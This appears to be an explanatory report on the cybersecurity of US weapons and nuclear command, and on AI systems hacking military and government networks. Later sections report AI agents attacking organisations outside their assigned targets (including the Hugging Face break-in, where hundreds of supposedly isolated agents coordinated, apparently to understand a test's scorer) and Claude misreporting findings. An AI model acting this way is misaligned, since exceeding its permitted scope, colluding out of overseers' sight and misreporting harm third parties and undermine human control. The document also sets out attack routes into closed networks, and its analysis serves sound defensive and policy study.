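Other limits on the tests probably hid flaws. Most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had 41 hours with the system. DOT&E has noted that testers generally find more vulnerabilities when they have more time. Testers looked for the easiest way in and did not try to list every flaw, so a developer who fixed everything in a test report could still have an insecure weapon.

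The tests also restricted which systems and routes of attack testers could use. One weapon relied on its contractor's corporate networks, which testers were not allowed to attack. Another team was not allowed to use classified networks to reach its target. Several tests restricted or simulated the weapon's links to other systems, although these links are among the main reasons for concern. The tests that GAO reviewed generally left out industrial control systems, and none covered counterfeit parts.

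Many officials were nonetheless confident that their weapons were secure, including some whose programmes had never had a security assessment. Officials at one defence agency could not point to any test results and instead listed the protections they had installed. Such a list is weak evidence, because red teams routinely got past badly installed protections.

The objections weaken the claim that a distant attacker could have quickly taken over most of these weapons. They do much less to weaken the claim that the weapons had serious flaws, because the limits on the tests mostly suggest that the testers missed some. An attacker who already had access to a weapon often needed little hacking skill. An AI would therefore not have needed exceptional skill to exploit many of these flaws, but it might have needed a lot of help to gain access to the weapons.

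### What has changed since the audit

The department began changing its rules before the audit appeared. From 2014 to 2018, it issued or updated at least 15 policies and guides on the security of weapons. A 2015 change required new weapons to keep working in what the department calls a "degraded cyber environment". The aim was resilience, meaning that a weapon's essential parts keep working during an attack. This matters because a pilot cannot switch off an aircraft in flight and wait for a repair. The Army, Navy and Air Force also set up offices to work on the problem.

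Better security rules take years to improve the weapons in service. GAO reported in 2026 that major programmes take just over 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability. At that pace, a weapon begun under the 2015 requirement would arrive in about 2027. Older weapons will remain in service for much longer. The Air Force plans to fly its mid-20th-century B-52H bombers through the 2050s.

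In March 2021, GAO reported that the programmes it examined had done, or planned to do, more security testing during development than earlier programmes had. Officials also told GAO that they had better access to experts and more guidance. Air Force Times' *Pentagon struggles to add cybersecurity to weapon contracts, watchdog finds* (2021) described this as an improvement in security measures since 2018. That description is fair, but the added measures don't show that red teams had begun to fail when they tried to hack the weapons.

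Missing cybersecurity requirements were a problem because, as GAO pointed out, a contractor only has to deliver what the contract specifies. Defense Daily reports that GAO reviewed five programmes: a radar, an anti-jamming system, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. Three of the contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when the department awarded them, and it changed three contracts afterwards to add some. Requirements added later could also be vague.

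None of the five contracts said how the department would decide whether the finished weapon met its security requirements. They tended to list protections the weapon must have rather than the results the department wants, such as keeping out unauthorised users. A contractor could fulfil such a contract by installing every protection on the list, even if a red team later got past them. One programme office tried to specify results but could not agree on them with the contractor. In *GAO's Protecting Military Weapon Systems from Cyberattacks (2021)*, a recorded interview, GAO's Bill Russell said that without good requirements in the contract, "you can't expect to get" good cybersecurity.

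At the time, only the Air Force had service-wide guidance on writing these requirements. GAO recommended that the department issue more.

By July 2026, GAO had found that fewer major programmes were completing cybersecurity assessments before key events than a year earlier. The department also has a faster route for weapons it wants to prototype or field within five years. Of 19 programmes on that route, only 4 had completed the recommended assessments, or planned to complete them, before moving to another route, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. Both shares are low, but the fall from 25% to 21% means little with so few programmes. Some of the others had tested or would test later.

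The Air Force planned to hold two key cybersecurity tests of a new B-52 radar after production had started, although the department's guidance suggested holding them during development. Officials said more generally that the radar is a mature design already used on some fighters and that the old one badly needs replacing. Those may be good reasons to start production, but it is less clear that experience on a fighter shows how secure the radar will be once engineers have connected it to a much older bomber.

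More of the department's weapons programmes reported using a "zero trust" strategy for controlling access than a year earlier, but most still did not. Some programmes told GAO they had no such strategy because their weapon had no network connection. This may well be true in some cases, but officials gave a similar reassurance in 2018, when testers thought programmes often misunderstood their own connections.

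Staff losses could slow further progress. Between January and June 2025, the department approved more than 48,000 employees, about 6.3% of its workforce, for a voluntary resignation scheme. Of the 48 weapons programmes GAO asked about staffing, 40 reported problems such as cuts or difficulty hiring. One programme office lost 38% of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of them. GAO does not say how many of those who left worked on security, but an understaffed office will probably find it harder to track 20 unfixed flaws.

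### What outsiders can no longer see

GAO's 2018 audit described what red teams had managed to do. The cybersecurity section of its 2026 assessment mostly tracks whether programmes test on time and follow recommended practices. These measures don't show how secure a weapon is, since a programme could meet them all and still have a vulnerable one.

The 2026 assessment's spending totals also exclude classified programmes, which GAO says account for a substantial part of military spending. The assessment lacks details on some of the programmes it does cover. For example, the Air Force did not approve releasing the cost or progress of software for a set of new sensors on the F-22 fighter.

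The department has a legitimate reason to keep vulnerabilities secret, and GAO itself left out details to protect particular weapons. But secrecy also hides repairs, so outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether the department eventually fixed the other 19 vulnerabilities in that report. A lack of public reports of flaws is therefore not good evidence of whether the weapons are secure.

DOT&E has been the other main public source, but it has become less visible. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reported that the department removed links to the office's annual reports from its website and called the removal "a proactive measure" for operational security. The reports stayed online for at least a while, and POGO republished them.

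Responsible Statecraft, a magazine published by a foreign-policy think tank, reports that the department cut the office's authorised civilian staff from 126 to 30 and the number of programmes it oversees from 251 to 152. The magazine is openly critical of the cuts. The military services have their own test organisations, so a programme that leaves the office's list may still face a red team, but Congress and the public would have less independent information about the result.

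The office had concerns about its tests before these cuts. An older annual report, quoted by the technology site OODA Loop, warned that the military's defences were improving, but not fast enough to outpace its adversaries, and that it was particularly unprepared for automated attacks and AI. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, January 2025) reported that the Pentagon's testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against threats such as AI and cyber attack. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E still asks for "significant and sustained investments" in test facilities that can imitate new threats, including those that use AI. A weapon that passes today's tests may therefore have held off a human red team for a few weeks, which is reassuring but does not show how it would do against thousands of attempts by a capable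 AI.

DOT&E says it has too little data to judge whether the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, which US Cyber Command uses for its operations, could keep working under cyber attack. The office had urged Cyber Command to speed up work on the system's requirements in its two previous annual reports.

All of this evidence is American, but it doesn't show that American weapons are less secure than other countries', because a government that publishes its failures looks worse than one that keeps them secret. Allies that buy American weapons presumably inherit some of the same flaws. Russian and Chinese engineers also have to update complicated machines that must not fail, but how well they have managed this is not publicly known.

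## Can an attack reach closed military networks and nuclear command?

Many command networks have no connection to the internet, so an AI system on an outside computer can't simply log on and look for flaws. The case against such an attack is even stronger for nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, write that American nuclear weapons "are not networked" and "cannot be directly hacked". They point out that the first nuclear weapons contained no computers, and that missiles can run on technology familiar to engineers in the 1950s. The United States also divides its weapons among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines hidden deep in the ocean.

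This argument works well for warheads but less well for nuclear command, because warnings and orders pass through many computers. Goldstein and Salib concede that an advanced AI might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders. Malware has got into closed networks before.

### Breaches of closed networks

In 2008, someone inserted an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Lynn (2010), then deputy secretary of defense, gave the official account in *Defending a New Domain*. A program on the drive copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command, which directs American forces in the region, and spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems. According to *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, a Pentagon news report, the breach happened when someone used a flash drive to move data from the unclassified network to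 the classified one. Lynn said that until then, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

The infected networks included SIPRNet and JWICS, which the armed forces and intelligence agencies use for classified communications, according to Lawfare. The first sign of trouble was the program "beaconing", or trying to send coded messages back to its creator (Nakashima, 2011, *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*). The department called the clean-up Operation Buckshot Yankee. Lynn considered the breach the most significant ever of US military computers (Daniel, 2010, *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures*).

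Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency. But Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, reports that some of the troops who contained the program found this hard to believe, since it was a variant of a fairly harmless three-year-old worm. If they were right, an ordinary worm reached classified networks without anyone targeting them. That would suggest the networks were less isolated, and the breach took less skill, than Lynn's account implies.

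Either way, the breach is good evidence that a program can get into a closed network, but weaker evidence that an attacker can do much with the program once it is inside. A program that needs instructions has to contact its creator, which is difficult from a closed network, and in this case the attempt led to the program's discovery.

Stuxnet shows that a program can do physical damage without constant instructions. It wrecked centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at an Iranian plant whose control computers had no internet connection. Its makers must have known the equipment well beforehand. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by the Pentagon's outside advisers, cites Stuxnet as a sign that attackers had moved from spying and disruption to destruction.

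### People, suppliers and maintenance

People, suppliers and maintenance connect closed networks to the outside world. People have to move data in and out, as they did in 2008, and they can make mistakes or betray their employer.

Attackers can reach a machine through its suppliers even if it never joins a network. In an operation that began in the late 1970s, Soviet intelligence obtained every keystroke from 16 electric typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. The Defense Science Board says the United States found out only because a friendly intelligence service tipped it off. The Board also says counterfeit parts are widespread in American military systems.

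North Korea has a similar problem. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, notes that debris from a rocket North Korea launched in 2012 contained parts from Britain, the United States and South Korea. It also cites reports that the United States had infiltrated North Korean missile systems and caused tests to fail. Missile tests often fail without sabotage, though, so the failures alone are not good evidence of it.

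Suppliers also hold designs, and the Defense Science Board says the Defense Department and its contractors have suffered "staggering losses" of design information, including details of which processes are automated and which ones people control. Stolen documents could give a state's AI some of the practice material it would otherwise lack.

A submerged submarine is about as isolated as a computer system can be, but it still needs repairs. Unal and Lewis warn that a breach could happen in dock, for example through technicians' test equipment. Johnson and Krabill (2020), in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*, worry that cheap, highly automated hacking tools could increase this danger, but they give no example of such an attack on a submarine.

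AI could help with each of these routes, but it would not remove the need for access:

| Route | What an AI could add | What an attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|
| People | More convincing deception, and programs that can act with fewer instructions | Someone to carry data or a device into the closed network |
| Suppliers | A faster search for flaws in commercial parts and stolen designs | Access to a factory, a shipment or a supplier's own network |
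| Maintenance | Help finding flaws in repair and testing equipment | A technician who connects that equipment to the target |

Without a human accomplice, an AI could probably get furthest by going through suppliers, because their office networks are usually connected to the internet. It would still have to alter something that the armed forces install and get the altered version past their checks.

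### How much of the skill could AI supply?

The Defense Science Board sorts attackers into six tiers. Those in the bottom two use known flaws, and those in the middle two can find new ones. Attackers in the top two can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in systems that are otherwise well protected. In 2013, the Board thought only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, could do this.

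AI models can now find zero-days in widely used software, so they could give many more attackers the skills of the middle tiers. The top tiers also require spies, money and access to factories, which a model can't supply by itself. In *Cyber Armageddon*, Unal (2018) likewise thinks an attack on nuclear weapons systems would take "extraordinary state-level capabilities" and virtual or physical access to closed networks.

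The Board reported that the Pentagon regularly checked that its nuclear forces were reliable and ready, but had not tested most of the systems from end to end against a top-tier cyberattack. The Board expected deterrence to last "only because" few states had top-tier skills, those states had a lot to lose, and the United States could work out who was behind a devastating attack. None of these reasons depends on the systems being secure. If AI gave the same abilities to attackers with little to lose, the Board's argument would be much weaker.

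That assessment is old, and later tests would probably be secret. The US government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review called the nuclear command system "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, reply that this could be true only at a single point in time, at best. Their report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, drew on a group of former officials, military leaders and technical experts. They knew of no publicly disclosed cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system. The evidence therefore comes mostly from accidents and attacks on other systems, and is stronger for some outcomes than others.

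### An unauthorised launch

To cause an unauthorised launch, an attacker would have to make a weapon fire, or make its crew fire it, without a genuine presidential order. Locks called permissive action links help prevent this by requiring secret codes before a weapon can be used. Crews also check their orders. Unal and Lewis report that an American submarine that receives a launch order at an unexpected time must surface and validate it.

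There is no public case of hackers launching a nuclear weapon. Unal and Lewis mention 2015 reports that German-owned Patriot air-defence missiles in Turkey had been hacked and had carried out "unexplained" commands. But their sources are technology news sites, and Patriots are conventional weapons, so the reports provide little evidence about nuclear launch.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider a forged launch order less credible than their other scenarios, although they think the risk may grow. This seems right, because an attacker who found a software flaw would still need any codes stored elsewhere and would still have to convince a suspicious crew that the order was real.

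Automation could weaken these protections. A retired Russian colonel said that Perimeter, a Soviet backup command system, needed a crew to carry out the launch order, although many people believed it would respond to an attack automatically. A country that removed such a crew would lose a check that doesn't depend on software.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer also consider theft, in which hackers disable a base's security systems while someone steals a weapon. They point to the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey. The authorities cut power to Incirlik, an air base where the United States stored nuclear weapons, and detained its Turkish commander. The episode shows how quickly a base can lose its normal protection, although no hacker was involved. Thieves would still have to reach the weapon and get past its locks.

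### A blocked order

An attacker could instead stop a genuine order from reaching the forces. The main safeguard is having several ways to reach each kind of nuclear force, using ground stations, satellites and mobile equipment. Unal and Lewis caution that the fixed systems are vulnerable to attack and that the United States has only a few mobile ones as backups.

In the best-known incident, a hardware failure at a base in Wyoming in 2010 cut off communication with a squadron of 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer say that a cyberattack could have done the same. The incident shows that one fault can cut off many weapons at once, but it doesn't show that an outsider could have reached the equipment needed to cause that fault. The president would still have had other missiles, submarines and bombers.

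Attacks on civilian systems show how communications can fail. In 2003, a worm called Slammer got into the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio and disabled a safety display for five hours. During a 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, hackers also blocked a power company's telephone lines, so customers could not get information about the blackout. Nuclear command communications should be much better protected than either of these systems.

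The Defense Science Board notes that "survivable" nuclear communications used to mean communications that could withstand a massive nuclear strike, and it wants the term to cover cyberattacks too. A backup link in another location is good protection against a bomb, but it may not help against a cyberattack if both links share the same software flaw.

Blocking communication between rival governments could also be dangerous. In one of Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer's scenarios, Russian commanders see a doubtful warning of incoming missiles and cannot reach their American counterparts to ask about it. An attacker might be able to cause this without breaking into any weapon or launch system.

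### A false warning

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer answer "Absolutely" when they ask whether a false warning could happen during a crisis. Warning systems have already failed without an attacker. In 1980, a faulty computer chip made American screens show incoming missiles, and in 1983, a Soviet system registered sunlight reflected off clouds as five missiles. Neither side launched, so both incidents are also evidence that the safeguards can work.

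The main technical safeguard is still a second, independent kind of sensor, but Unal and Lewis call this method "not infallible" because an attacker may be able to interfere with the communications that carry the sensors' data.

A made-up example shows how much independence matters. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of corrupting each of two fully independent sensor systems. The chance of corrupting both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Now suppose both systems send their data through one computer, which the attacker has a 0.2% chance of corrupting. The chance of corrupting the data from both rises to about 0.21%, which is 21 times as high, even though the sensors are no easier to attack. Outsiders don't know how much the real systems share.

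The other safeguard is human judgement, which needs time. Johnson and Krabill write that American operators have less than three minutes to assess the first signs of an attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says the whole decision has traditionally had a window of roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which sensors detect later, could cut this to under ten.

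Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think the most likely culprit behind a false warning would be a third country or a non-state group. A state at odds with the United States would have little reason to provoke a nuclear strike on itself, and would be more likely to attack warning systems to hide a real launch. The spread of hacking skill through AI could therefore matter most for false warnings, since it might help attackers who want two other countries to fight. They would still need access to the warning systems, or some other way to mislead the people who rely on them.

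### Lost confidence

A country can also lose confidence in its nuclear forces even if the weapons would work. Unal and Lewis point out that a government may not know whether someone has already attacked its systems. Searching for hidden changes may not reveal the answer. The Defense Science Board describes finding deliberately planted flaws in complex systems as extremely difficult and prohibitively expensive.

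Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer argue that a false but credible claim to have put malicious code into a weapon could have the same effect as doing so. A country known to have a very capable AI hacker could probably make that claim more convincingly than others, even if its AI had never gained access to the weapon.

The safeguards include making key weapon parts in secure factories, testing the systems and keeping several kinds of nuclear force, so that doubts about one need not extend to the rest. The experts doubt that technical measures alone will be enough. Herb Lin, a member of the study group, expects nuclear weapons systems to remain vulnerable whatever improvements governments make, and concludes that countries must change their nuclear posture to compensate. Another member, Andrew Futter, who wrote *Hacking the Bomb*, thinks the most urgent task is to get nuclear-armed states to agree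 to prevent the most dangerous situations.

It is hard to predict whether such doubts would make leaders more cautious or make them feel pressure to use their weapons before losing them. Johnson and Krabill report that Chinese analysts regard even spying on China's nuclear command networks as highly escalatory, while Russian analysts tend to see their own networks as more isolated and therefore safer. So the same intrusion could cause more alarm in Beijing than in Moscow, and an intruder who only wanted information might start a crisis by being discovered.

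### Shared systems and new equipment

Nuclear command also depends on outside systems. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer note that nuclear systems rely on the electricity grid, which defence officials do not control, and that some satellites support both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker who disabled a shared satellite to win a conventional battle could appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

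Countries could promise not to attack one another's nuclear command systems, but Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think nobody could verify such a promise where nuclear and conventional systems are closely integrated. They suggest separating the two, which would take sustained effort because unintended connections could remain. The Defense Science Board proposed isolating a small part of the conventional force from everything else, for example 20 aircraft from a fleet of hundreds. These aircraft would be slightly less useful in ordinary conditions but far more useful during a major cyberattack. The Board thought it would be unaffordable to protect every system this way.

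Age has probably protected some nuclear equipment, since a machine with few digital parts and no network connection gives a hacker little to attack. But old equipment wears out, and its replacements usually contain more software and may be easier to connect to other systems. In a later report, the Defense Science Board advised that new nuclear weapons systems should not be "networked by default", according to Federal News Network. In another study, the Board expressed "deep concerns" about threats, including cyberattacks, to the command systems the president uses, according to Inside Defense.

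Old systems are not necessarily isolated either. Unal and Lewis write that an Obama-era report found potential vulnerabilities in Minuteman missile silos, linked to an internet connection, that could have made the missiles' guidance malfunction. Their source is a newspaper opinion article by Bruce Blair, so the public evidence is thin. If the account is accurate, Goldstein and Salib's statement that the weapons "are not networked" was too simple for at least part of the arsenal.

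Modernisation could also improve security. New equipment can include protections that designers in the 1970s never considered. Slezak, summarising the Nuclear Threat Initiative's research, suggests that AI could continuously monitor the health of command systems during a crisis, but adds that any AI system is also a new target for hackers.

Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He considered its use in neighbouring systems, such as those that analyse intelligence, "all but certain". Leaders might then unknowingly rely on conclusions that an AI had helped to produce. An attacker who could mislead that AI might influence a nuclear decision without breaking into the nuclear network.

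### What would a much more capable AI change?

Those who think a direct attack is nearly impossible and those who worry about warnings and communications can both be right, because they focus on different risks. Goldstein and Salib write mostly about weapons, while Unal and Lewis, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, and Shanahan are more concerned with the information that reaches leaders.

The AI Frontiers essay argues that no government is likely to let an AI decide on nuclear war, because leaders would never give up such an important decision. It predicts that AI will instead increase the danger by fuelling arms races, misleading people and leaving them less time to think. This is a good argument against the popular fear that governments will hand the decision to an AI, but it has little bearing on whether an AI could break into nuclear command systems, because a hacker does not need to be given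 authority.

A third group expects future AI to overturn these judgements. Goldstein and Salib discuss a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on advanced AI, that superintelligent systems could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones, which would make hacking unnecessary. Goldstein and Salib are unsure, partly because seawater limits how far useful signals from a submarine can travel, no matter how capable the AI analysing them is.

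An attacker would also have to disable nearly all of a country's nuclear weapons to remove its "second-strike capability", the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. The researcher Sam Winter-Levy discusses the importance of this capability in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Suppose a country has ten independent groups of weapons and the attacker has a 95% chance of disabling each. The chance of disabling all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one group can retaliate. A flaw shared by the groups could improve the attacker's odds considerably, but the attacker could hardly test the plan beforehand.

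How fast AI improves may matter as much as how good it eventually becomes. Rodriguez, summarising the same interview, writes that very fast progress could open "windows of vulnerability" before other countries have time to adapt. With slower progress, they could replace weak equipment, add backups or move their forces.

Johnson and Krabill wrote in 2020 that AI could not yet credibly threaten a country's ability to retaliate, and that its effect on nuclear security was "largely theoretical". AI systems have since become far better at hacking, but public tests of this ability use ordinary software and simulated company networks. The results are good reason to worry about the commercial products that nuclear command may depend on, but they can't show whether an AI could defeat several separate systems and the people who run them.

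Governments may react before anyone knows whether AI can hack nuclear command systems. Goldstein and Salib warn that a country afraid of losing its arsenal to AI might let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. Either step would make the country harder to disarm in a surprise attack, but would also raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. Fear of AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if no AI ever hacked such a system.

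## Have AI systems got into military or government computers?

An AI model has found flaws in classified American computers during an authorised test, and hackers appear to have used AI to get into at least one less protected government system. There is no public evidence that an AI has disrupted a military command network, fed commanders false information or made forces obey a forged order. Much of what is known comes from unnamed officials, or from companies describing their own products.

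| Case | Who directed the AI | Furthest outcome reported | Evidence of the AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos on classified US systems, 2026 | US agencies, in an authorised test | Finding flaws, or breaking in according to a senator | One unnamed official and one second-hand quotation |
| NSA work on foreign networks, 2026 | The NSA | None made public | Unnamed officials |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Nobody directed it at this victim | Breaking into a private company | The developer's report and an outside investigation |
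| US government websites, summer 2026 | Nobody directed it at these sites | Looking for a way in | The developer's disclosure |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hackers whom Anthropic linked to China | Reading data | The developer's report |
| Spy agencies' unclassified system, 2026 | Unknown hackers | Exposing data | Unnamed people familiar with the case |
| Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command, 2026 | Unknown hackers | Unclear, but one source called it low-impact | A press report |
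| Air Force's Cloud One, 2026 | No AI role established | Getting in | None |

### The Mythos test on classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the most alarming claim. He told a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and that it took hours where others might take weeks. Warner said his source was General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. According to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Rudd had told him this in a private briefing, and the NSA had made no official statement. Warner was arguing that companies should have to test their most advanced models before release, so he had a reason to choose a striking example.

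After The Economist quoted Warner, social media users turned his remark into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, cautioned against reading the quotation literally. He thought the result "surely depends" on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and said he should have added those caveats to his article. His wording suggests he was making an informed guess, since he did not claim to have seen the test. He did not say that Warner had misunderstood Rudd.

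Two days later, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, reported in KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together, and that Mythos had found some vulnerabilities within hours. That did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

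Warner described a break-in, while the official described finding flaws, which is the lowest row on the scale of outcomes. Both accounts could be roughly true if Mythos found the flaws quickly and a red team later used them to get in. But if nobody exploited the flaws, Warner's version is wrong. The official's version is safer to rely on because it is more precise and the official spoke to reporters directly, although it still comes from one person whom outsiders can't question.

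The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) points out that this was a red-team exercise, in which agencies ran Mythos against their own systems. Nobody has claimed that an outside attacker took part. But the public still doesn't know several things that would show how impressive the result was:

- The testers may have given Mythos source code, network diagrams or passwords that a foreign attacker would have to steal.
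- Mythos may have worked on live systems or on replicas, which might have lacked some of the real defences.
- Mythos may have started inside the classified networks, with no need to gain initial access.
- People may have chosen the targets, corrected the model's mistakes or done some of the work with other tools.
- "Almost all of our classified systems" could include command networks, or it could mean a selection of less important systems that the agencies chose to test.
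- It is unclear whether anyone was watching for the attack, or whether Mythos would have escaped notice.

The speed is also hard to interpret without knowing how long people would have taken on the same systems. Warner's mention of weeks suggests that a human team would have been much slower, but nobody has published such a comparison. In one of the weapons tests GAO described in 2018, two people got in within an hour. A fast result might therefore be due as much to a system's weakness as to the AI's skill.

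Other models may be able to do similar work. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote to the Trump administration, which had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but "not uniquely good". They wanted the order lifted, so they had a reason to play down how unusual the models were. But their view is consistent with AISI's tests, in which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 got similar scores.

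Later reporting supports the narrower account more than Warner's. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article in the Philadelphia Inquirer from August 2026, reports that senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos. This suggests that Mythos was finding real flaws in military computers, but it doesn't show that the model broke into most classified systems.

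### How armed forces use AI for hacking

The NSA kept using Mythos even though the Pentagon had banned Anthropic's products from military use. Anthropic had refused to supply them without assurances that the armed forces would not use them for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that officials called the NSA's use "experimental". Many officials wanted an exception for a company their own department was trying to punish, which is decent evidence that they found the model useful.

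Some of this work was offensive. According to the same article, the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and tests were under way to measure how well it could hack into highly protected foreign networks. A recently departed senior official said that giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". No results are public, so this is evidence that the United States thinks AI might get into such networks, but not that AI has done so.

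The article also mentions spending on AI to test military networks and "even nuclear codes", to make sure an adversary's AI could not crack them. This is one of the few public signs that anyone has tested a part of nuclear command against AI. But "codes" could mean several things, and the article gives no results. Testing whether an AI can break a code would reveal little about whether it could mislead a warning system or block a genuine order.

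American military hackers began buying AI tools before Mythos existed. In the summer of 2025, a company called Twenty signed contracts worth up to $12.6 million to help them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025). Twenty aims to automate and speed up breaking into targeted networks. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that 2026 was the first year Cyber Command had money set aside for AI programmes, and that it was using some of it to try commercial products.

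Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, told a conference in October 2026 that the command was building "an agent workforce" to work alongside people. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the effort started in April with a few roles, such as exploitation analysts and data engineers, and has since expanded to designing an entire Cyber Protection Team of AI agents. Eubank said the command was using these abilities across missions to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network".

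Eubank said that "all work right now" has a human in the loop, and that the command gives agents more freedom as they prove reliable. He gave no figures for how often they succeed or need correcting. His account shows that the Army intends to use agents in attacks, but it doesn't show whether they have broken into anything.

The Army also wants some agents to act against intruders on its own networks. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that a programme called Project Griffin had attracted more than 100 proposals from companies, and that the Army had chosen two. The first awards were for technology that responds to an attack within limits set by a human operator. Such an agent would need considerable access, so an attacker who misled or controlled it could do more damage than one who took over an ordinary office computer.

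Participants in NATO's 2026 Crossed Swords exercise used OpenAI's models to build and test AI agents for cyber operations, according to Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). The exercise emphasised keeping people in charge.

A state that used AI to break into a rival's command network would have good reason to keep it secret. The victim might also keep quiet if it noticed the break-in, or might never learn that an AI had been involved. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that military agencies haven't succeeded. Official enthusiasm is also weak evidence of success, since agencies often describe a new technology optimistically while still seeking money to develop it.

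### Attacks that nobody ordered

In 2026, AI agents also attacked organisations that nobody had told them to attack. These cases are relevant to how likely agents are to attack without being told to, as well as to how capable they are. In most of them, the developers had set the agents a hacking task and the agents went beyond the intended targets, which is different from deciding to hack while doing office work.

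In the largest known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a July test of their hacking skills. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and there was no sign of a wider plan to gain power.

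The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a military network, its owners would have spent that week looking for a culprit and might well have suspected a hostile state. An attack that nobody ordered could then cause a crisis between governments even if it did little damage.

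On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had also broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, the earliest of them in April. None of the victims in these incidents or the Hugging Face attack was a military command network, but together the cases are strong evidence that agents can break into some real organisations, because the developers had records of what their models did and little to gain from admitting it.

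The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. Probing a website means looking for a way in, and many government sites are open to the public. The case is therefore better evidence of what agents may attempt without instructions than of whether they can get into government computers.

AISI studied the same tendency in a simulation. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters against harmful hacking switched off. Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

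These rates matter because organisations may run an agent thousands of times. If the runs were independent, Astra would have about a 97% chance of completing at least one such attack in ten runs (1 − 0.708¹⁰), and Sol about 48%. But AISI chose a situation in which an attack was possible and might help with the task, so the figures don't apply to everyday work. The filters would also probably have stopped some of the attacks.

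The comparison also mixes an agent's willingness to attack with its ability to succeed. An agent counts towards the 29.2% only if it completes the attack, so Sol might have tried nearly as often and failed more. Either way, an agent that can complete more of the attacks it starts is more dangerous to a military network, even if it is no more willing to start them.

Armed forces might have this problem with their own agents. An agent with permission to test one military network could cross into another, or a defensive agent could attack a computer that it wrongly identified as the source of an intrusion. There is no public report that either has happened. The risk is still a reason to take the Army's human checks seriously, especially since supposedly isolated agents communicated with one another in the Hugging Face case.

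### Hackers who use AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said the hackers broke into a small number of them, including government agencies that it did not name.

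According to Anthropic, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret. Anthropic's account of how much Claude contributed is probably reliable, because the company could see what its model had done. It could see less of what happened inside the victims' networks, and outsiders could not check most of the details.

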